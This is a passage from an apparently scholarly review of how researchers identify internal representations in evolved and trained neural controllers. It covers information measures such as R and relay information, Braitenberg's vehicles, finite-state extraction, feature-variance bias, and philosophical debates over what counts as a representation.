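Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami followed this up by comparing three types of controller: Markov Brains, recurrent neural networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network with an extra set of stored values, which it updates by multiplication and addition so that information can last for many steps. For each type, they evolved 400 populations of 100 agents over 10,000 generations on a similar block-catching task with 64 starting conditions. Perfect performers emerged in 154 runs with Markov Brains, 130 with recurrent networks and 64 with LSTMs, and most of the analysis covers only these.

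For each perfect performer, they calculated R between each hidden unit and each of three facts about the block, namely its size, its direction and its location relative to the agent. They then measured how much this information overlapped, which they called smearedness. Suppose a unit holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. Each pair of facts contributes the smaller of its two values, so the unit's overlap is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. The total over all units measures how much single units mix facts. The same calculation over pairs of units measures how much each fact is spread across the network.

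On both measures, information was most localised in Markov Brains and most smeared in recurrent networks, with LSTMs in between. Hintze and colleagues attribute this to the wiring. A logic gate in a Markov Brain affects only the few units it writes to, whereas recurrent networks and LSTMs connect nearly every unit to every other. Smearedness can differ even when information is distributed in the same way, because doubling every value of R doubles the smearedness.

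Hintze and colleagues then tested the agents with noisy sensors, giving each reading a set probability of being replaced by a random 0 or 1. Markov Brains withstood the noise best, followed by LSTMs and then recurrent networks. They conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise. The evidence for this is thin, because their trend line runs through just three points, the averages for the three network types, which also differ in their wiring and in whether their units hold continuous values. A more convincing test would vary smearedness within one type and keep the rest as similar as possible. Hintze and colleagues also point out that they evolved all their networks, so the results may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

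### Selecting for R

If internal information about the world helps an agent, rewarding it during evolution might produce better agents. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, evolved Markov Brains on the block-catching task with the fitness function

$$\text{fitness} = 1.1^{a}\left(\frac{R}{R_{\max}} + 1\right)$$

where a is the agent's performance and R_max is the largest value that R could theoretically have. An agent with the maximum R would therefore be twice as fit as an equally successful agent with none. Over 128 runs of 10,000 generations, populations under this rule adapted faster and reached a higher average performance than populations selected for performance alone.

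Selecting for measures other than R also helped. Of the eight measures that Schossau and colleagues tried, five helped on this task, and genome length and sparseness of connections helped most. Genome length is hardly a measure of representation, so an improvement under selection for R is weak evidence that R measures representations.

In Schossau and colleagues' explanation, the agent also does not need to use the information when it first appears. A mutation may store something about the block in a unit that does not yet influence the motors. Ordinary selection would not favour this mutation, and it would probably disappear by chance. The bonus for R preserves it, and a later mutation may connect the unit to behaviour. They state that an agent might represent an approaching threat without responding to it, or perform well using only its sensor readings.

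Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, repeated the comparison with 800 runs of 40,000 generations. Selection for R again improved performance, but when he added sensor noise after evolution, the two groups did not differ significantly. Kirkpatrick attributes the benefit to the dynamics of evolution, not to differences in the structure of the evolved networks. If so, selection for R helps evolution find good controllers, but these need not rely on internal information more than other good controllers do.

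### Information that no single unit holds

In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) calculated the mutual information between each feature of interest and each of the 255 possible groups of their controllers' eight memory units. Unlike R, this calculation does not account for information in the sensors. The fragmentation of a feature is the size of the smallest group that predicts it. In this study, the prediction usually had to be perfect.

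One task was to read a stream of random bits and output the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In one Markov Brain that did this perfectly, two memory units together predicted the fifth output, but neither unit alone held any information about it. The network had compared each bit with the next, storing 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. It later recovered the first bit by comparing the stored value with the second bit in the same way. If both bits were 1, for example, the stored value was 0. This differs from the second bit, so the network output 1, the value of the first bit. Bohm and colleagues compare this to encryption, with one unit holding the key to the other, and say that it is common in evolved Markov Brains.

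This finding complicates the comparison of smearedness, which used the R of one unit at a time and so can miss information that exists only in a combination of units. Markov Brains may therefore look more localised than they are. It is unclear how much this matters for block-catching, since the clearest examples come from the memory task.

Bohm and colleagues also evolved agents on a harder block-catching task, in which the agent had to catch blocks of the middle size only if they were moving right. The memory units of agents that performed perfectly often lacked complete information about the block's size or direction, even in the last quarter of a trial. In one such agent, a single memory unit controlled the motors by then, and the sensors had no influence. The agent was already in the right place relative to the block and only had to keep moving in the right direction. Bohm and colleagues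 suggest that agents may discard information once they have acted on it, or in effect store it in their own position.

Their method could not always identify which units caused an effect. In the most complex of the three block-catching networks they describe, two different groups of units predicted the next state of one memory unit equally well. One group may have caused that state while the other only correlated with the cause. Checking the wiring can sometimes rule a group out, but in this network the connections allowed either group to be the cause.

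### Whether R identifies representations

The unit with no outgoing connections shows that calculating R cannot separate information that is merely present from what Marstaller and colleagues call "information that is specifically used as a representation", although they claim that R helps to do so. The evolutionary evidence does not establish that the information is used either, because selection for performance should favour useful information but can also leave by-products in place. Hintze and colleagues say that recurrent networks probably hold some information about the environment by design and must then evolve to use it. R would be positive both before and after they evolved to use it.

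R can also be high because the agent's behaviour affected the world. Suppose an agent starts beneath a stationary block, and a random internal bit sends it left or right. Once the agent has moved out from under the block and its sensors are off, the internal bit predicts which side of the agent the block is on. R for the block's location is 1 bit, although the block never influenced the internal bit.

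Marstaller and colleagues use R to explain why some agents do better than others, and that explanation requires the information to affect what the agents do. This requirement applies even if R was meant to define a sense of "representation" and people may define words as they like. Many philosophers also require that a system use a state before the state counts as a representation.

Hintze and Adami, two of the originators of R, later developed a measure that takes a network's output into account. Their paper *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines relay information as the information that a group of hidden units shares with both the input and the output, given the states of the other hidden units. They condition on the other units because an idle unit might copy the state of a working one and so appear to relay information.

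To test relay information as a measure, Hintze and Adami trained two networks, each with 20 hidden units, to recognise handwritten digits. They built one from ten separate parts, each with two hidden units and trained to detect a single digit, so they knew in advance which units did what. They trained the other in the usual way on all ten digits. They then silenced groups of hidden units and recorded the loss of accuracy. Relay information accounted for at least 75 per cent of the variation in this loss in the network built from parts, and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary network. They attributed the weaker result to information being spread over many units.

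Relay information is therefore a useful guide to which units matter, but it has the same limitation as R. Any measure calculated from recorded activity alone must give units A and B in the hand-built robot the same score, although only A affects the steering.

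## How human categories get projected onto a network

Before calculating R, a researcher must choose which facts about the world to include, and every interpretation of a network involves a similar choice. The researcher can then attribute to the network a category that exists only in the researcher's own description, even before anyone has looked inside the network.

### Guessing the mechanism from the behaviour

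Vehicles 3a and 3b in Braitenberg's *Vehicles* show how easily people turn a description of behaviour into a list of parts. Each is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and two motors, one for each wheel. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, which runs at full speed in the dark and slows when light reaches the sensor. In 3a, each wire connects a sensor to the motor on the same side of the cart, while in 3b the wires cross.

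Vehicle 3a turns towards a lamp, slows as it gets closer and stops facing it. Vehicle 3b also slows near the lamp, but it turns away, speeds up and leaves, perhaps to slow again near another lamp. Braitenberg playfully described 3a as loving the light and 3b as an explorer.

An engineer who had seen only the behaviour of 3a might propose this mechanism:

1. One component compares the two sensor readings and stores which side is brighter.
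2. A second turns the cart towards the stored side.
3. A third estimates the distance to the lamp from its brightness.
4. A fourth decides when the lamp is close enough and stops the motors.

For 3b, the engineer might add a memory of the lamps already visited and a rule for losing interest in them.

The carts have only the two wires. Suppose each motor's speed is 1 minus the reading of the sensor connected to it. The lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.6 and the right one 0.4. In 3a, the left wheel runs at 0.4 and the right wheel at 0.6, so the cart turns left, towards the lamp. In 3b, the speeds are swapped, so the cart turns right, away from it.

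A cart's rate of turning to the left depends on the speed of its right wheel minus that of its left. If the left and right sensor readings are l and r, this difference is (1 − r) − (1 − l) = l − r for 3a and r − l for 3b. The movement of the whole cart therefore makes the comparison that the engineer assigned to a separate component, and neither wire carries the result. 3a also stops without deciding to, because when it faces a nearby lamp, both readings approach 1 and both speeds approach 0. 3b slows down for the same reason, but if it points even slightly to one side of the lamp, it turns further to that side. Its sensors then receive less light, so its motors speed up.

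Without opening the cart, an observer could test whether 3b remembers the lamp by carrying it back to where it first approached the lamp. If it remembered the lamp, it should behave differently the second time, but it repeats its path. This experiment rules out only that particular memory, and experimenters can test only for mechanisms they have thought of.

Harvey, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, argues that it is pointless to label the physical parts of an artificial agent with mental terms. A clock can run fast, but no cog in it is in a "state of running fast". Similarly, "attracted to light" fairly describes what 3a does in a room with a lamp, but neither wire is attracted to anything. Harvey doesn't mind people explaining a thermostat as a little person who checks the temperature and passes on a message, but he objects when the aim is to explain how physical parts produce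 such abilities, because the little person already has them.

That seems right for words like "love" and "decide". Harvey would also keep "representation" out of physical descriptions, which is more debatable, since some philosophers think the word can be defined physically. Cliff and Noble doubt that evolved controllers contain representations. They allow that a representation proposed by an outside observer may at best be a placeholder for a causal mechanism that nobody has identified yet. The engineer's four components could be useful placeholders, as long as the engineer then looked for the physical wiring.

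### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about a similar mistake in their own programs. He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), an online note, reproduces the passage as Melanie Mitchell quoted it in a paper on fallacies about AI.

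The label on a unit in a trained network is slightly better supported than the name of McDermott's loop, because a researcher usually names a unit after recording its activity, whereas a programmer can name a loop before it has run. But the label tends to imply more than the evidence shows. For example, a reader who sees only the name of the fighting creatures' Health module could easily assume that it tracks health at every level, or that the creature uses it to protect itself. The test established neither, because it only compared normal health with sharply reduced health.

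McDermott's remedy of using neutral names also works for units. Suppose we claim that the hand-built robot turns left because unit A detects that the light is on the left. If we rename the unit G1, the claim becomes that G1 has a high activation when the left reading exceeds the right one, and its positive weight to the output turns the robot left. This still explains the turn. Unit B, renamed G2, also has a high activation when the left reading exceeds the right one, but its weight to the output is zero. That description doesn't explain the turn, although "B detects the light" sounded as good an explanation as "A detects the light".

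Neutral names are hard to remember and make a paper tedious to read. A practical compromise is to name a unit after the test it passed, such as "reacts to a cut in health". This also helps with planning experiments, because someone who thinks of unit A as the direction unit will move the lamp around but may never try dimming it.

### Dividing a continuous state into pieces

Researchers can also introduce categories through the way they measure a network. Many have tried to describe recurrent networks as finite-state machines, which have a limited number of separate states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. To extract one from a network, a researcher records the hidden activations over many steps, groups similar ones, treats each group as one state, and notes which state follows which.

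Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the resulting machine may reflect the researcher's choice of regions. One of his examples is a rule for updating a number x between 0 and 1, which can stand in for the state of a network. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part of the result. Starting from 0.2, the values are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 (from 1.6), then 0.2 again. The table compares Kolen's division of the range into thirds with a division into halves.

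| Division | Region now | Possible next regions |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | L (below 1/2) | L or R |
| Halves | R (1/2 and above) | L or R |
| Thirds | A (below 1/3) | A or B |
| Thirds | B (1/3 to 2/3) | A or C |
| Thirds | C (2/3 and above) | B or C |

With halves, the current region doesn't help predict the next one, so a one-state machine that tosses a coin between L and R is enough. With thirds, the machine needs three states, because C never follows A, B never follows B, and A never follows C. One researcher could report that the network produces symbols at random, and another that it has learned a small grammar with three forbidden transitions. Both tables are correct, and the rule for x is the same in both.

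Both machines also appear to involve chance, though the doubling rule has none. The values 0.4 and 0.6 are both in B, but 0.4 leads to 0.8, which is in C, and 0.6 leads to 0.2, which is in A. In the theory of such machines, two conditions count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. By that definition, 0.4 and 0.6 belong in different states. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because the rule doubles small differences at every step, so a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after eight steps.

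Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network of three units. The network output A when the first unit was below zero and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points, all within 0.01 of a common centre. After one step, every point gave B. After 17 steps, some gave A and others B, and by 50 steps the points had spread over the whole region in which the network's activity stayed. A researcher who had treated the original cluster as one state would have concluded that the network behaved unpredictably.

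The choice of regions can change even the type of machine that seems necessary. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, considered a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's of nearly the same length. Across wheels of many speeds, the runs can be of any length, so a machine that checks whether they match needs a memory that can grow. A single stack is enough, because the machine can add an item for each r and remove one for each l. Linguists call such a set of sequences a context-free language. If the observer uses three regions, each turn gives three matching runs, and a single stack is no longer enough. The sequences from the same wheels then form a language in a more demanding class, the context-sensitive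 languages.

The results depend on using sequences from many wheels, because one wheel at one speed produces at most three different pairs of runs. Kolen and Pollack therefore also described a single system that gives both results, with a rotation speed that changes slowly and chaotically.

Kolen's conclusion that the researcher's bias determines whether a continuous system is equivalent to a finite-state machine is too strong for some networks. For example, the self-connected unit from the start of this report settles at 0.17 if it starts below 4 and at 7.83 if it starts above. Dividing its range at 4 therefore follows a boundary in the unit's own dynamics. Dividing it at 6 would put 1 and 5 in the same region, though they settle at different values. If inputs come quickly, even the division at 4 fails the strict definition of a state, because a brief input could push the unit past the boundary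 from 3.9 but not from 0.17. A two-state description is accurate if the unit has time to settle between inputs.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén likewise regard it as well established that recurrent networks can reliably hold the states of a finite-state machine as regions of their activity. They add that such networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. Das and Mozer instead trained a network to pull its activity towards a limited set of discrete states. Researchers can expect to find separate states in such a network only because they designed it to have them.

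For an ordinary network, a researcher can test a proposed region by starting copies of the network from different points within it, giving them the same long series of inputs, and comparing their outputs. If the outputs diverge, the region combines states that the network treats differently. Kolen concedes that this doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the extracted machine and will throw the network away.

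### What is easiest to see

A researcher who avoids all these mistakes may still describe only part of what a network does, because some of the information it uses accounts for very little of its activity. To measure this, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to give two answers at once. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. After training, the network gave both answers perfectly on new examples.

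Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer depended on each feature. This is roughly the reverse of a probe, since it predicts the activations from the feature. If φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, with the average subtracted, and φ̂(x) is the best linear prediction of that list from the feature's value alone, the share of the variance that the feature explains is

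$$1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert \varphi(x) - \hat{\varphi}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert \varphi(x)\rVert^2}$$

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

A network can use both features equally well despite this difference. Suppose one hidden unit is at 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another is at 1 or −1 depending on the hard feature. Each output needs only the sign of its own unit, so both outputs are always right. But the first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

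To check that the trained network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could reverse every answer about one feature without changing the answers about the other, unless the adjustment was extremely large. Reversing answers about the harder feature took a smaller adjustment, as expected from its smaller share of the variance.

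Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, gave a misleading picture of this network. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components of the activity, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than guesses. The researchers had to keep at least four components before the hard answers improved on guessing. Most single units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. Labelling each unit with the property that fits it best would therefore miss much of the evidence that the network computes the hard feature, which it does perfectly.

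Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Researchers often judge two networks alike if the inputs that produce similar activity in one also produce similar activity in the other. By this measure, networks that computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

Part of the imbalance arises because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To find out whether exactly one of X and Y is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check separately for X without Y and Y without X. These methods produce different hidden activity, and the final yes-or-no answer predicts that activity poorly. The gap disappeared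 when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted activity related to any combination of the four relevant inputs.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, though the network computed them all perfectly.

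Simple features do not always dominate. In some image-recognition networks, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, some training methods combined with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. All these networks learned by gradient descent, so the results do not show whether evolved controllers have similar imbalances.

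Lampinen and colleagues compare the risk for research as a whole to searching under a streetlight, because researchers may keep studying the features that produce strong signals. Interventions only partly solve this problem. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same analyses that favoured the strong features, so an experiment can confirm that a strong feature matters without revealing that another exists.

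### Using labels as hypotheses

Researchers still need human categories, as the hard feature shows. Lampinen and colleagues could find it in 5 per cent of the variance because they had chosen it and knew what to look for. An analyst who didn't know that the network was counting four inputs would probably have dismissed that activity as noise. Even the experiments that expose a wrong label depend on someone proposing a better one.

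A category is less likely to mislead if the researcher treats it as a hypothesis and writes down its rivals before collecting the data. For unit A in the hand-built robot, someone might propose that it registers which side is brighter, the ratio of the left reading to the right one, or the difference between them. All three fit the first observation, an activation of 0.881 when the readings were 0.9 and 0.4. Two further pairs of readings separate them:

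| Proposed label | Readings 0.45 and 0.2 | Readings 0.6 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter side | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Ratio of readings | 0.881 | Above 0.881 |
| Difference between readings | Below 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Actual activation | 0.731 | 0.881 |

The first pair halves the difference but keeps the ratio the same, while the second raises the ratio but keeps the difference the same. Only the last label predicts both results. Stating the predictions in advance matters because someone who saw 0.731 first could keep the label "brighter side" by adding that the unit is less active in dim light. If two properties always change together in the stimuli, as an object's width and shape can, no amount of data will show which is the cue.

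Researchers can also repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same inputs. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, a linear probe could identify the easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. Random connections pass on a good deal of information about the inputs, and researchers have also found units in untrained networks that look like place cells. High accuracy in the trained network was therefore no evidence that training had produced a representation of the easy feature. The trained network did rely on that feature, however, so the control can show that information was present before training but not whether the trained network uses it.

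It also helps to compare the full set of labels with everything the network does. In the two-answer network, a researcher who had found only the easy feature could change it, see that the hard answers stayed correct, and conclude that the labels were incomplete. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing behaviour this completely, but accept that this is much harder for natural systems with many possible inputs and outputs.

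An intervention can misleadingly appear to confirm a label. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows with constructed examples that an altered state can fall outside the range the network normally produces and activate pathways that are otherwise idle. The output may then change exactly as expected if the label were right, although the network normally produces it in a different way. Comparing the altered states with ordinary ones can reveal when this might have happened.

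## What a state must do to count as a representation

Researchers can agree on what every unit in a network does and still disagree over whether any of its states represents anything. This dispute has centred on simple evolved controllers since the early 1990s. Cliff, Noble and Harvey doubt that these controllers contain representations, while Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin argue that even a simulated worm with five steering units needs representations. The two sides disagree partly about what the networks do and partly about what a state must do to count as a representation.

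### Controllers without a model of the world

Cliff and Noble surveyed seven projects that had evolved controllers for simulated or real robots. One controller moved a camera head towards a triangle and away from a rectangle, and another used sonar to guide a robot to the centre of an enclosure. Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis that had found representations of the kind used in classical AI, where a system builds a description of its surroundings and then reasons with it. An engineer could easily have designed such a system for any of these tasks, but the evolved controllers solved them in other ways.

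One simulated robot had two light detectors and travelled to the centre of a round room with a black wall. Its recurrent network tended towards certain patterns of activity in certain situations, such as at the centre, so an observer could say that one pattern represented the centre. Cliff and Noble reply that the network had no stored copy of the readings at the centre and no mechanism for comparing such a copy with the current readings. Each reading changed the network's state, the state moved the robot, and the movement changed the next reading, until the robot reached the centre and stayed there.

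This is good evidence that the robot had no stored goal, but weaker evidence that it had no representations at all, because a state can carry information about where the robot is without being a copy of anything. Cliff and Noble also admit that most of the people who built these machines were sceptical about representation, and so had an interest in not finding any. They therefore call for an operational definition, a procedure that an independent person could follow to find out whether a system uses representations. They concede that until people agree on one, arguments for or against representations in evolved visual systems are unsound.

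### Who represents what to whom

Cliff and Noble base much of their case on Harvey's *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992), which treats "represent" as a relation between four things: "P is used by Q to represent R to S". P is the symbol, Q is the user, R is what the symbol stands for and S is the audience. Cliff and Noble give the example of the letters "mast", which English writers use for a pole on a ship and writers of Serbo-Croat use for ointment or fat. The letters alone don't determine either meaning, so a claim that P represents R is incomplete unless it specifies Q and S.

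When a researcher writes that a pattern of activity represents a wall, Q and S can be the researcher and the reader, and Harvey has no objection. But if the representation is supposed to be internal to the network, Q and S must be parts of it, and someone has to decide how to divide the network into parts. In the hand-built robot, Q could be the hidden layer and S the output unit. The hidden layer would then use A's activation to represent the brighter side to the output unit. If we instead group A with the output unit, A's activation is no longer a message between parts. Harvey concludes that an internal representation makes sense only relative to a division that an observer has chosen.

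One could prefer divisions with many connections within each part and few between parts. Harvey points out that layers, the most common choice, usually fail this test. There are also many possible divisions. The five hidden units of Beer's controller can form two groups in 15 ways. Because every unit connects to every other, the wiring gives little reason to prefer one grouping over another of the same sizes.

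Harvey's argument makes it harder to say who represents what to whom, but it does not affect claims about causes. Exchanging A's activation makes the robot steer as if the light had changed sides, wherever we draw the boundaries. A researcher can therefore largely meet Harvey's demand by naming the part that responds to a state and showing experimentally that it responds as predicted.

Cliff and Noble also worry about the audience, S. If the agent itself uses the pattern, some part of the agent must read it. That part is a homunculus, a smaller agent inside the agent. If it understands the pattern through its own representations, those need a reader too, and so on without end.

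The regress ends if the reader is simple enough. The output unit in the hand-built robot "reads" A by multiplying A's activation by 4 and adding the result to its other inputs, which takes no understanding. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, explains that classical AI uses the idea of little people only as a metaphor for internal parts that an observer can usefully interpret as sending and receiving information. The hidden reader is therefore a problem only if an explanation gives it the ability being explained, such as recognising a lamp.

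### Being wrong

For Cliff and Noble, a state must also be able to misrepresent something to count as a representation. They claim that the states of simple evolved machines cannot do this. They quote an example from Brooks and Stein, in which a wire in a robot carries a positive voltage whenever something red is visible. An observer may say that the voltage represents something red, but for the robot the voltage is the presence of something red, because the robot has nothing else to compare it with.

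It seems we can't rule out error. Suppose a lamp is on the left of the hand-built robot, but its reflection in a mirror makes the right sensor read 0.9 and the left one 0.4. Unit A's activation is then 0.119, and the robot turns right, towards the reflection. A is wrong if it represents which side the lamp is on, but right if it represents which sensor reading is higher. We need some reason besides the unit's pattern of responses to choose between these interpretations.

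The history of an evolved controller might provide that reason. If the fitness function rewarded reaching lamps, then approaching a reflection is a failure by the standard that shaped the network. But a fitness function scores the behaviour of the whole agent, so it takes a further argument to show that the failure was a false state in unit A rather than, for example, a limitation of the sensors.

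The amount of information a state carries cannot be the standard for whether it represents correctly. Baker and colleagues, in *Use and usability*, imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about location as before, but the person makes errors. The same can happen with a single unit in a network. A unit that is on only when the light is on the left carries 1 bit about the light's side, and so does a unit that is on only when the light is on the right. If we replaced one with the other and left the rest of the network alone, no information would be lost, but the agent would turn the wrong way every time.

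### What a diving bird needs

Cliff and Noble extend their argument to animals, including gannets, which dive into the sea at up to 24 metres per second. A gannet must fold its wings just before it hits the water, because it cannot steer after the fish once they are folded and will injure itself if it folds them too late. Cliff and Noble favour David Lee's explanation, in which the bird times this using only the image on its retina, without an internal model of the space below it.

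As the bird approaches the water, every point in the image moves outwards from a centre of expansion. Suppose the bird is at height Z and falling at speed V, and a point on the water is a sideways distance X from where the bird will land. With suitable units, the point appears at a distance r = X/Z from the centre of the image, and it moves outwards at dr/dt = XV/Z². Dividing one by the other gives

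$$\tau = \frac{r}{dr/dt} = \frac{Z}{V}$$

which is the time left before impact if the speed stays constant. At a height of 12 metres and a speed of 24 metres per second, τ is half a second, and the bird can obtain this value without knowing its height or its speed.

This makes a detailed model of the scene unnecessary. But a nerve signal that tracked τ and triggered the folding of the wings would carry information about the time left, and would affect behaviour because it carried that information. It could also be wrong, since a bird that is still accelerating hits the water slightly earlier than τ predicts. Cliff and Noble object that nobody has said which parts of the gannet are Q and S, but the nerve cells that control the wings are a reasonable candidate for S. The example therefore counts against elaborate internal models, but not against simpler kinds of representation.

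### Wheeler's two challenges

Wheeler's early paper sets two conditions for a state of a controller to count as a representation. The state must be causally correlated with conditions in the environment and with particular behaviours, and identifiable subsystems of the controller must use it. Wheeler doubted that evolved recurrent networks would meet these conditions. Yamauchi and Beer had evolved networks that produced sequences of outputs in response to triggers. These networks spent most of their time moving towards attractors, the patterns in which a network's activity tends to settle, and often did not reach them, although attractors are an obvious place to look for representations.

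A pattern that a network hardly ever reaches can explain little of its behaviour. But the states the network passes through on the way can carry information and affect its outputs. Wheeler accepts that someone might work out how subsystems respond to these passing states. He still objects that it may not make sense to divide the network into subsystems that detect and use information.

Wheeler (2005), in *Friends Reunited?*, is more sympathetic to representation but describes two challenges to it from evolutionary robotics. One is nontrivial causal spread, where factors outside the nervous system account for flexible behaviour that people usually attribute to representations. Braitenberg's carts, whose wheels do the comparing, are a simple example.

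Wheeler thinks that representation can survive this challenge. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, Wheeler (2002), in *Friends Reunited?*, the nervous system needs to be the source of only some of the flexibility, provided that it also has two features, arbitrariness and homuncularity. Arbitrariness means, roughly, that a different physical state could have done the same job if the rest of the system had treated it accordingly. Unit A has this feature. If we reverse the signs of its incoming weights, its activation with the light on the left becomes 0.119 instead of 0.881. If we also change its weight to the output from 4 to −4, and C's from −4 to 4, the output is still 0.821 and the robot still turns left. Homuncularity means that the system divides into parts that can be described as communicating.

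The other challenge, continuous reciprocal causation, threatens homuncularity. It occurs when the contribution of each component varies greatly with context and over time. Logistic units are sensitive to context even in small networks. If a unit's other inputs sum to zero, an extra input of 0.4 raises its output from 0.5 to 0.599. If they sum to 5, the same input raises it only from 0.993 to 0.996. In a recurrent network, that unit's output may in turn alter the unit that sent the extra input, so the roles of sender and receiver keep changing. Harvey raises a similar difficulty for brains. In primates, more fibres run to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the cortex, from the visual cortex than from the retina.

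The seriousness of this problem depends on how much a unit's contributions vary, which an experimenter can measure by making the same small change to the unit at many moments and in many situations. Fitzpatrick evolved his own agent on Beer's task and found that perturbing either of two hidden units could make it treat a diamond as a circle, but only within a limited period. The units' contributions varied, but one could still say what they did during that period. If a unit's effects changed size and direction from moment to moment without any pattern, saying that it carries a particular message would explain very little. Wheeler thinks it is far from obvious whether biological nervous systems are like this.

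### Worms that need a memory

*Evolving artificial minds and brains*, by Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, begins its case for representation with chemotaxis, or movement guided by a chemical. An animal with a sensor on each side can compare the two readings and turn towards the higher one. An animal with only one sensor must compare its current reading with an earlier one to tell whether the concentration is rising. At a current reading of 0.6, for example, it should keep going if the previous reading was 0.5 but turn if it was 0.7.

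The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, seems to face the one-sensor problem. It has sensors in its head and tail, but it can still climb a chemical gradient without the tail sensors, and those in its head are too close together to register a useful difference. Ferrée and Lockery had trained a simulated network of five linear neurons to steer such a worm, and derived from it the rule

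$$\text{turning rate} = b + a_0 C + a_1\frac{dC}{dt} + a_2\frac{d^2C}{dt^2} + \dots$$

where C is the concentration and the other letters are constants. With only the first two terms, the simulated worm swam in circles. Adding the third, which depends on how fast the concentration is changing, made it climb the gradient, and it could do so even without the second term.

According to Mandik and colleagues, this rule shows what the network computes but not how. They proposed that the sensor's activation carries information about the current concentration and that signals in the feedback connections carry information about the past one. To test this, they evolved worms in Framsticks, a program that simulates bodies and their physics. They designed the bodies and wiring by hand and evolved only the weights. One part of each network generated a rhythmic swimming motion. The steering network had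 five neurons: one sensor, three hidden units and one output. Fitness was the total distance a worm travelled in its lifetime. Food extended a worm's life, so finding it gave the worm more time to travel.

Mandik and colleagues compared three kinds of network for steering simulated worms. The first had sensory input and feedback connections, the second had sensory input but only feed-forward connections, and the third was blind, with feedback connections but no sensory input. They evolved four populations of each kind for 240 million steps of the program. Worms with both a sensor and feedback swam up the food gradient and stayed near the peak, as real worms do. Feed-forward worms, despite their sensor, did no better than blind worms, which found food only by accident.

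The result shows that networks of this kind need feedback to solve the task, but not what the feedback signals carry. Mandik and colleagues did not alter any of these signals in an evolved worm. The conditions differed in more than memory. Five neurons that are all connected in both directions have 20 connections, whereas a feed-forward network of five neurons can have at most 10, so evolution had fewer weights to adjust in the feed-forward worms. There was also no blind feed-forward condition, so the claim that sensing gave feed-forward worms no advantage relies on a comparison with blind worms that had different wiring.

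A worm might also use its feedback differently. Dunn and colleagues trained similar networks, removed the unneeded neurons and connections, and suggested that the remaining feedback regulated the delay between sensing and turning. Mandik and colleagues reasonably reply that a delay alone cannot produce chemotaxis. But a feedback signal could also hold a running average of past concentrations, or simply record whether the concentration has been rising.

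An interchange intervention could separate some of these possibilities. Suppose an experimenter records the feedback signals of a worm that has just sensed the concentration rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and copies them into a second worm whose sensor now reads 0.4. If the signals encode the past concentration of 0.5, the second worm should turn, because 0.4 is lower. If they encode only that the concentration is rising, it should keep going.

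### Information and isomorphism

Mandik and colleagues draw a general conclusion about what representations are from the worm's memory state, which they argue must carry information about the past concentration to guide the worm up the gradient. They add that it can carry this information only if the network's states are isomorphic to the concentrations, meaning that a one-to-one mapping between them preserves relations. In a thermometer, for instance, each height of the column corresponds to one temperature, and a taller column corresponds to a higher temperature.

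They defend this requirement by pointing out that concentrations and activations both have a natural order. If one level of activation can carry information about one concentration, they say, a slightly higher level can carry information about a slightly higher one. They find it hard to see how evolution could produce the information without the matching order.

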